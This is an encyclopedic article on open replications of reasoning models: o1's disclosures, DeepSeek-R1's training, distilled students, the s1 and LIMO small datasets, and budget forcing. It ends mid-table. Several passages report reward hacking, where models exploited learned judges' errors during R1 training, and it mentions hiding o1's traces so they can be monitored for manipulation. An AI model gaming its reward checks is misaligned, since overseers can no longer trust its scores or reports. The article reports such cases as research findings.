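# Open replications of reasoning models: s1, budget forcing and distillation

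## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models, September 2024 to January 2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it gives its answer. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 and also released six smaller models trained on R1's output. University groups and small companies soon built other reasoning models, including s1, which was trained on only 1,000 examples. These efforts are called open replications. The name is somewhat loose, because the builders set out to reproduce the long working and the scores, and nobody outside OpenAI could check a training method against o1's.

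### Tokens, training and test-time compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it answers questions badly.

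Supervised fine-tuning improves on this by training the model to imitate good responses. The developer gathers questions *q* with good responses *c* and adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log p(*c* | *q*), where p(*c* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, gives the objective in this form. Training on an example makes each token of the response a little more likely, given the tokens before it. When the examples come from another model, researchers call the procedure distillation, the source model the teacher and the model being trained the student.

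Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without worked solutions. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the finished program against test cases, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The method needs a reliable check, so it was applied first to mathematics and programming.

Before o1, developers improved models mostly through larger pretraining runs, which need ever more human text. The alternative is to keep the model the same size and use more computation on each answer. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so if it must answer immediately, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing intermediate steps adds computation and lets later tokens build on earlier results. The computation used to produce an answer is called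 test-time compute, usually measured in reasoning tokens, and test-time scaling is a rise in accuracy as that compute increases.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to use more compute at test time: extending a single chain of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and choosing among them (by majority vote, for instance), and searching over unfinished solutions, where a program expands promising beginnings and drops the rest. They add that, despite the word "scaling", accuracy may not keep rising under every method.

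### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and what it held back

The main public record of o1's training is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), an announcement dated 12 September. It centers on two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a US school mathematics contest of 30 problems a year. Accuracy rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the computation used for answering in the other. Both charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation.

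The second chart led people to talk of a second axis of scaling. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interpreted the two curves as the start of a shift from scaling only training computation to scaling the computation used for both training and answering. OpenAI noted that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining.

o1 scored much higher on the 2024 AIME than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, which solved 12% of the problems according to the announcement's main text and 9.3% according to its appendix. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. The two higher figures reflect sampling and selection as well as longer reasoning, so how a later model compares with o1 depends on which figure is used.

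OpenAI disclosed little about the method beyond saying that it was a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and used data efficiently. The announcement doesn't give the training problems, reward rule, model size or cost. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI made o1 use more or less computation on an answer, although the second chart depends on this.

OpenAI also withheld the reasoning traces, apart from a few showcase examples from the early version, o1-preview. Users saw a model-written summary instead. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison found it frustrating that developers paid for the hidden tokens without seeing them.

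OpenAI cited three considerations in deciding to hide o1's reasoning traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for safety. It explained only the last. Developers might one day read the traces for signs that the model is manipulating the user, but this works only if the traces accurately record the model's reasoning. OpenAI therefore would not train them to comply with its policies or to please readers. Traces without this training may contain things OpenAI does not want to show the public, so it hides them.

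The argument is a reasonable case for keeping raw traces from ordinary users, but a weaker one for keeping them from researchers, where the competitive motive probably mattered more. A raw trace can be used directly as an example for supervised fine-tuning, so anyone who collected traces in bulk could have tried to distil o1.

With so little information, outsiders at first guessed that o1 relied on search over partial solutions, as the Go program AlphaGo did. In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues proposed a recipe for reproducing o1 that centred on search. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) had already built trees of reasoning steps, used a second model to score each step, and drawn on the trees to make long training traces.

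### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training that followed. It appeared as a preprint in January, and *Nature* published a fuller, peer-reviewed version in September.

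DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero, which it trained without supervised fine-tuning. It used a short template to prompt the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and fixed rules rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for following the format. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that, in long training runs, the model learns to exploit such a judge's errors, a failure known as reward hacking.

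The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compares each attempt with its siblings. If attempt *i* earned reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the format reward is left aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing attempts at the same problem makes that network unnecessary.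 To keep training stable, the method limits how much weight a single update can give to a changed probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

Over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Responses grew longer even though length was not rewarded. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and accuracy and response length both jumped, so part of the late gain came from the higher limit.

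It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning created and how much it drew out of the base model. DeepSeek-R1 concedes in its appendix that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models and a good deal of worked mathematics and code. (Whether DeepSeek had also copied OpenAI's outputs on purpose became a separate dispute.) As a control, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before any o1 trace could have reached the web. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that the method works without leaked reasoning traces, but it doesn't settle how much such traces contributed to R1-Zero's much higher score.

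### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one trace. The model was also weak on tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, starting again from the same base model.

R1's training began with a "cold start", supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand traces. Most of these originally came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept traces that were readable and had correct answers, then had human annotators and the chat version of V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. Next came a round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. DeepSeek then sampled several responses to each of a large set of prompts from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, added material on writing, factual questions and translation, and fine-tuned on the combined data. A final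 round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

DeepSeek-R1 reports scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a response follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a response to another model's.

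| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on selected outputs | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final round (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the later stages recovered little more than that loss. R1-Zero still scored higher than the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%. The longer pipeline mostly improved readability and general usefulness. Reinforcement learning alone had already produced most of the mathematical ability, which was encouraging for anyone hoping to replicate the result with a simpler recipe.

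R1 appears roughly level with o1 on contest mathematics. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, a gap of less than one problem. DeepSeek took o1's figure from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The 2025 contest took place after R1's release, so its problems could not have leaked into R1's training. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%.

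The R1 paper also showed that sampling repeatedly from an ordinary model is a poor substitute for this training. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

DeepSeek had tried tree search and the scoring of individual reasoning steps, the ideas that outsiders first attributed to o1. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and using a model to score them led to reward hacking. Tree search had too many possible continuations to explore, and it was difficult to train a model to judge half-finished solutions. DeepSeek said its failures did not rule these methods out, but a model could reach o1's scores without them.

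### What $294,000 paid for

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper was the first to disclose the model's training cost, $294,000. That figure covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of the total, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself.

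The R1 figure leaves out the cost of training the base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts that cost at $5.576 million, assuming the same GPU rental price, so R1's own training added about 5% to it. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure also excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, the training of the six smaller models, and salaries.

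The omitted costs are large. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model published with its training data and code, cites V3's number as an example of the habit of quoting a single dollar figure. It instead reports elapsed time for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips even though the team was mostly applying a recipe it had already worked out. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning has so little settled theory that each new base model needs several runs to find good settings. A group that already had a strong base model and a working recipe could perhaps repeat R1's last stages for a few hundred thousand dollars. DeepSeek spent more than that to find the recipe, but nobody outside the company knows how much more.

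### The distilled models

For most researchers, the smaller models mattered more than R1, which is far too large to run on an ordinary university machine. DeepSeek took four Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. It trained each on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's own fine-tuning stage, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces and 200,000 were other material. The examples average some 5,400 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. Each model went through the set two or three times. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve the models considerably.

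On AIME 2024, the Qwen students scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6%, from smallest to largest, and the Llama students scored 50.4% and 70.0%. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. But a student can learn to reason at length from traces and still lack a larger model's knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on a programming benchmark.

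DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and all six distilled models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the MIT license lets anyone use and build on the models, but that the release is not open source without the training data. Zhang and colleagues list the 800,000 examples and the settings of the training stages among the missing pieces. The revised R1 paper announces a public release of the data but gives the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address.

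Because R1 shows its reasoning traces, anyone could build a substitute for the missing dataset by giving it problems and keeping the responses with correct answers. OpenAI had prevented this with o1 by hiding its traces.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning on one base model

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could improve a smaller model as much as distillation. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on the same base solved 72.6%, between seven and eight more of the 30 problems than the model trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model also led on the other three benchmarks, by 17 points on programming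 and under 3 on an easier mathematics set.

For someone with one mid-sized model and access to a strong teacher, distillation is the more practical choice. The distilled student was probably also cheaper to train. The reinforcement learning run had to generate more than five million attempts, at 512 per step, while fine-tuning reused 800,000 finished texts.

But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The student learned from the outputs of a model about twenty times its size that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore compares a small model's exploration with a large model's, and gives little evidence about imitation versus exploration in general.

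It is also a single run, with settings close to those DeepSeek used for the 671-billion-parameter model, so the 47.0% may reflect those settings as much as what a 32-billion-parameter model can learn. DeepSeek-R1 reports that DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, yet Qwen2-Math-7B, of the same size, improved markedly. The choice of base model and the details of training evidently matter a lot, and later open projects got much more out of reinforcement learning on small models.

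DeepSeek also did not test the obvious combination of distillation followed by reinforcement learning. A student that only imitates its teacher has no clear way to surpass it. Zeng and colleagues had raised this objection to distillation before R1 appeared, and DeepSeek accepted that going further might still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. DeepSeek trained every student on all 800,000 examples, so the results did not show how many a student needed.

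## Training on 1,000 examples: s1 and other small datasets, January to May 2025

Within weeks of R1's release, two university groups reported that training on about a thousand examples, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000, substantially improved performance in contest mathematics. The better-known project is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Contextual AI. They looked for the simplest method that would give both strong reasoning and test-time scaling, and released the model, data and code.

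### Building the s1K dataset

The team first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMath, a collection of math problems from websites. Others came from science olympiads, standardized tests such as the SAT, and AIME contests up to 2021. The team also added two small sets of its own: 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, and 23 brain-teasers typical of interviews for trading jobs. It sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking and saved the reasoning trace and answer. Users could see the traces of this Google reasoning model, unlike those of o1. The team then removed questions that shared an 8-gram (eight consecutive words) with the benchmarks it planned to use.

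Three filters reduced this pool to 1,000:

- **Quality.** Dropping failed requests and badly formatted questions, such as those that referred to missing images, left 51,581.
- **Difficulty.** Two ordinary Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted each question. The team dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496. The larger of the two was the model it was about to train.
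- **Diversity.** Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favouring long traces. Each question was half as likely to come up as the one with the next-longest trace, so the longest had about an even chance.

The final set spans about 50 subjects. The team took 384 of the questions directly from sources it trusted, including old AIME papers and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of these questions appear in the tests, but two of the tests contain questions of the same kind.

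A later Claude model graded the 1,000 traces and judged only 53.6% correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still show how to break up a problem and recheck a step. The filters also made a high error rate likely, since they favored hard questions with long traces, where a teacher fails most often.

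Some answers marked wrong may be correct. For *Light-R1*, a project at the Chinese company Qihoo 360, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) inspected training problems that their model never solved and found that over half had reference answers that were incorrect or impossible to check automatically. A filter that discards the problems a model can solve will tend to keep these.

In June 2025, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether filtering answers helps. It reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data, most of them with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student model averaged 61.4% on mathematics benchmarks when trained only on mathematics answers that a GPT model had verified, and 64.8% when trained on a random selection of the same size. None of the answer filters tested clearly beat keeping every answer, so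 the s1 team's tolerance of errors looks sound.

### Seven chip-hours and what they leave out

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, in 315 updates that made five passes through the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours.

Press coverage put the cost of s1 at under $50. The paper gives no dollar figure, but 7 chip-hours would cost that much at about $7 an hour, so the number is plausible for the final training run. Like the $294,000 for R1, it covers only the last step. It leaves out:

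- the pretraining and instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba paid for;
- the development of Gemini, which supplied the traces;
- the generation of some 210 million tokens of traces (59,029 at an average of 3,600 tokens), of which the final dataset uses 4.7 million;
- the two Qwen models' attempts at the questions, and Claude's grading and sorting;
- the trial runs. At the same hourly rate, the 59,000-example run alone would have cost about $2,800.

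The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the fine-tuning with the published data. It is little help in estimating the cost of creating a reasoning model when no strong base model or teacher exists.

### How s1-32B scored

MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 science questions from GPQA. Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons.

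| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting point) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The abstract of *s1* gives s1-32B's lead over o1-preview on competition mathematics as "up to 27%", which is a relative figure. The difference on AIME 2024 is 12.1 percentage points, or between three and four problems. s1-32B also came within one problem of its teacher, which scored 60.0% on AIME 2024. On the science questions, o1-preview was ahead by nearly 14 points, so s1-32B matched it only in mathematics.

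A gap of three or four problems is small on this test. The s1 team ran each problem once, always taking the most probable next token, and the untrained Qwen model scored 26.7%. Wen and colleagues averaged 64 runs of the same model and got 16.6%, three problems fewer. The s1 team also reports that changes in batch size or in how the chips divide the work can alter one token in a long trace and lead to a different answer. The 7.5-point lead on MATH500 is more reliable because it is based on far more questions.

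### Whether the choice of examples mattered

To test their selection method, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets of the pool and on all 59,000 examples. In this comparison, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on s1K, 36.7% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 26.7% after training on 1,000 examples chosen only for variety of subject. Training on the full pool gave 53.3%.

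The 95% confidence intervals for the differences from s1K are wide. They run from 3 to 27 points worse for the random set, from 10 to 40 points worse for the varied set, and from no difference to 37 points worse for the 1,000 longest traces. For the full pool, the interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The team concludes that the full pool offers no substantial gain, but the interval doesn't rule out a gain of 20 points, or six problems. On MATH500 every set scored between 90.4% and 93.0%, so even the random set came close to the best score. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of test questions. A second random draw of 1,000 examples, or a second training run, might have produced different results.

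Guha and colleagues later tested similar ideas at larger scale. Selecting hard questions, or questions that drew long responses, raised average scores by about 4 to 6 points over random selection, which supports the difficulty filter. Increasing variety by mixing 16 sources of programming questions, instead of using the best two, lowered the average from 41.3% to 36.4%. This only partly tests the s1 method because it varied the source of the questions and not their subject. Collecting 16 answers to the same question worked about as well as collecting answers to new questions.

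The length limit on training examples had as large an effect as the choice of data. When the s1 team cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% lost their endings. The resulting model had seen few complete reasoning traces followed by an answer. It scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and used about 20,700 tokens per problem, while the model trained on whole examples scored 50.0% and used about 7,000.

### Better traces: s1.1 and LIMO

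A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, which it trained on the same 1,000 questions with new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Without budget forcing, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of seven problems. The starting model and training procedure were also unchanged, so the new traces probably caused the gains, although some of the improvement may be noise. Traces from Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's.

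However, stronger models do not always make better teachers. Guha and colleagues found that models trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored about 7 points higher on mathematics than those trained on traces from R1, even though R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on several of their benchmarks. The form of the traces evidently matters as well as the ability of the model that wrote them.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built the other small dataset. They started with tens of millions of problems and used models, including R1, to discard those that were too easy. They gathered solutions from people and several models, kept the correct ones, and selected those with clear structure and frequent checking. This left 817 examples. After training on them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the s1 team also used, averaged 57.1% on AIME 2024 over 16 attempts per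 problem.

In one experiment, the LIMO group sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the worst. In a second experiment, the group kept the same teacher and varied the questions. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score of 51.5%, about 16 points higher than training on easier problems. The group attributes the gain to the problems' difficulty, but past AIME problems are also the most similar to the test, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

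Ye and colleagues also report that their 817 examples beat a public set of 114,000 from the OpenThoughts project, which gave 50.2% with the same starting model. That comparison is doubtful because the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 68.0% for the OpenThoughts team's own model, which used the same data and starting model. Ye and colleagues probably trained or tested the larger dataset under less favourable conditions.

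### What more data bought

Several other groups published distillation datasets in the same months. The NovaSky team's Sky-T1 preceded R1 and used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Bespoke Labs adapted Sky-T1's method to R1's traces for Bespoke-Stratos, which led to the OpenThoughts project. *Open R1* (2025) describes a plan by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's pipeline.

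The table gives scores after supervised fine-tuning, without budget forcing. The groups tested their models in different ways, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Dataset | Examples | Teacher | Student size | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | several models and people | 32B | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| s1K | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 32B | 50.0 | 26.7 |
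| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 32B | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 32B | 43.3 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 32B | 63.3 | – |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | R1 | 32B | 73.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | R1 | 32B | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | R1 | 32B | 72.6 | 54.9 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 7B | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | R1 | 7B | 29.3 | 25.3 |
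| Open-R1 | 350,000 | R1 | 7B | 52.7 | – |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | R1 | 7B | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | R1 | 7B | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 7B | 69.0 | 53.3 |

For 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's outputs, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 79,000 raised scores on AIME 2024 by about 16 points, or five problems. Ten times more data produced no further gain that this test can detect. On AIME 2025, s1.1 scored about as well as the OpenThoughts model, which had 114 times the data, and Light-R1 beat both by about 14 points. Light-R1's examples were all mathematics, while OpenThoughts and DeepSeek also covered programming and science, so the table understates what the broader datasets achieved.

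The smaller students needed far more data. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 15 points as its training set grew from 17,000 to 114,000 examples, and another 31 as it grew to a million. The last improvement, to 69.0%, involved few additional examples and came mostly from a better recipe, including the change of teacher.

Open-R1 and Light-R1 showed that other teams could match DeepSeek's distilled models without its private data. Hugging Face's OpenR1-Distill-7B scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model in the same comparison, but it trailed on MATH500, 89.0% to 93.5%. According to its model page, Hugging Face started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model family DeepSeek had used.

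Wen and colleagues trained first on 76,000 problems and then on about 3,000 of the hardest. The first stage raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.6% to 69.0%, and the second raised it to 73.0%. Further training on pairs of right and wrong solutions, followed by merging several versions of the model, raised it to 76.6%. They put the training cost at $1,000. The second stage lowered the science score from 64.3% to 60.6% because the training concentrated on mathematics.

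They also trained DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 800,000 examples, on the 3,000 hard problems. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 54.9% to 65.9%, so a small, hard dataset can evidently supplement a large one as well as replace it.

### Did fine-tuning activate an ability that was already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen was pretrained on so much reasoning data that it already had the ability to reason, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that if a model has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, the number of examples it needs depends on how complete that knowledge is and how well the examples show its use, not on how hard the task is. Both groups took the idea from LIMA, a 2023 project that turned a pretrained model into a usable assistant with 1,000 examples.

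A model could hardly learn competition mathematics from s1K. The dataset has only 98 questions on number theory and 109 on geometry, and nearly half of all its traces reach answers marked wrong. But a model could learn from it to write at length, check its work and try another approach when one fails.

LIMO also tested the role of pretraining directly, by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model but was pretrained on less mathematics and code. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it also limits the practical claim, since a thousand examples are enough only with the right starting model.

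The comparison does not isolate pretraining, though, because Alibaba had also instruction-tuned both models and may have improved that stage too. Zhang and colleagues note that most replications started from instruction-tuned Qwen models, which learn from fewer examples than the base versions. Some of the "latent" ability may therefore come from Alibaba's own fine-tuning.

Contamination would also undermine the hypothesis, because if Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems and their solutions, fine-tuning might have drawn out memorized solutions instead of an ability to reason. The s1 team checked its own examples for overlap with the tests, but not Alibaba's data. AIME 2025 is better evidence because the contest took place after Qwen2.5's release. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 scored 13.6% on it without fine-tuning, while s1.1 scored 50.0% and LIMO 44.5%. Memorized problems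 can't explain gains of that size, although they may have inflated the 2024 scores. MATH500 is less trustworthy, since Wen and colleagues found that several open training sets contained dozens of its questions, word for word or with only the numbers changed.

The strong form of the claim, that fine-tuning only activates what the model already knows, fits the later results less well. If it were true, scores should level off after a small number of good examples. They nearly did at 32 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter students kept improving up to a million examples. Guha and colleagues also found that the s1.1 and LIMO datasets produced weaker 7-billion-parameter models than their own data did. Smaller models may need more examples because their knowledge is less complete, which would be consistent with the LIMO hypothesis. But without an independent measure of how complete a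 model's knowledge is, almost any result would be consistent with that hypothesis.

Yang (2026), one of s1's lead authors, argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, that because 1,000 examples are enough, reasoning must already be present in the pretrained weights, and that pretraining therefore limits what every later method can achieve, including reinforcement learning. Yang offers no new experiment to support this, and the limit on later methods doesn't follow from reasoning being present in the pretrained weights. The s1 result shows that a little fine-tuning can bring out a lot of reasoning ability in one well-prepared model, but not how much a long run of reinforcement learning could add.

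## Budget forcing and its retests, January 2025 to 2026

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted s1's accuracy to rise with the amount of reasoning, as in OpenAI's second chart for o1. They devised budget forcing, which needs no further training, and described the result as the first reproduction of OpenAI's test-time scaling curves. Later tests found that most of the curve came from cutting reasoning short, and that making a model reason past its normal stopping point helped little and sometimes hurt.

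### Cutting reasoning off and extending it

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons by inserting or removing the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the program running the model inserts the marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", once it reaches a set length, and the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait" when the model produces it. The model then continues reasoning, often by rechecking its earlier steps.

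The paper illustrates the extension with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". s1-32B spelled the word out, missed one of the two r's near the end, and counted two. The program replaced the end marker with "Wait". The model reread the question, spelled the word again and answered three.

To compare budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, the team ran each method several times at different budgets. If f(a) is the accuracy when the model uses an average of *a* reasoning tokens, the three measures are:

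- control, the percentage of runs that stayed within the length limit;
- scaling, the average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs, where *b* is the longer run, so that a positive value means accuracy rose with length;
- performance, the highest accuracy in any run.

One alternative to budget forcing was to use the prompt, either to set a limit in tokens or reasoning steps or to ask for short or long reasoning. Another was rejection sampling, which generates new responses until one fits the limit.

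| Method | Control (%) | Scaling | Best AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100 | 15 | 56.7 |
| Token limit in prompt | 40 | −24 | 40.0 |
| Token limit in prompt, plus forced stop | 100 | 13 | 40.0 |
| Step limit in prompt | 60 | 3 | 36.7 |
| Step limit in prompt, plus forced stop | 100 | 6 | 36.7 |
| Request for short or long reasoning | 50 | 25 | 36.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 100 | −35 | 40.0 |

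Budget forcing gets perfect control because the program enforces the limit. Limits stated in the prompt failed because the model could not count its own tokens, even after training on examples labelled with their lengths. The model used 7,939 tokens on average when the prompt allowed 1,024, and wrote 123 steps when the prompt allowed 16. The slope of −24 for token limits means little, because actual lengths varied only between about 7,100 and 8,300 tokens, and dividing by such small differences magnifies noise. Asking for short or long reasoning gave the steepest slope, but that figure comes from only two runs.

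With rejection sampling, accuracy fell as the length limit rose, even though a looser limit gives the model more room. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, also required an average of 655 tries per problem. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. Selecting short traces therefore also selects easier successes, so comparing a model's naturally short and long responses is a poor way to judge the effect of extra reasoning.

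### What "Wait" added to s1 and s1.1

The table shows what happened when the team extended the reasoning of s1 and of s1.1, the version trained on R1's traces.

| Model | Extensions | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 | 1 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| s1 | 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 | 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
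| s1.1 | none | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 62.6 |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

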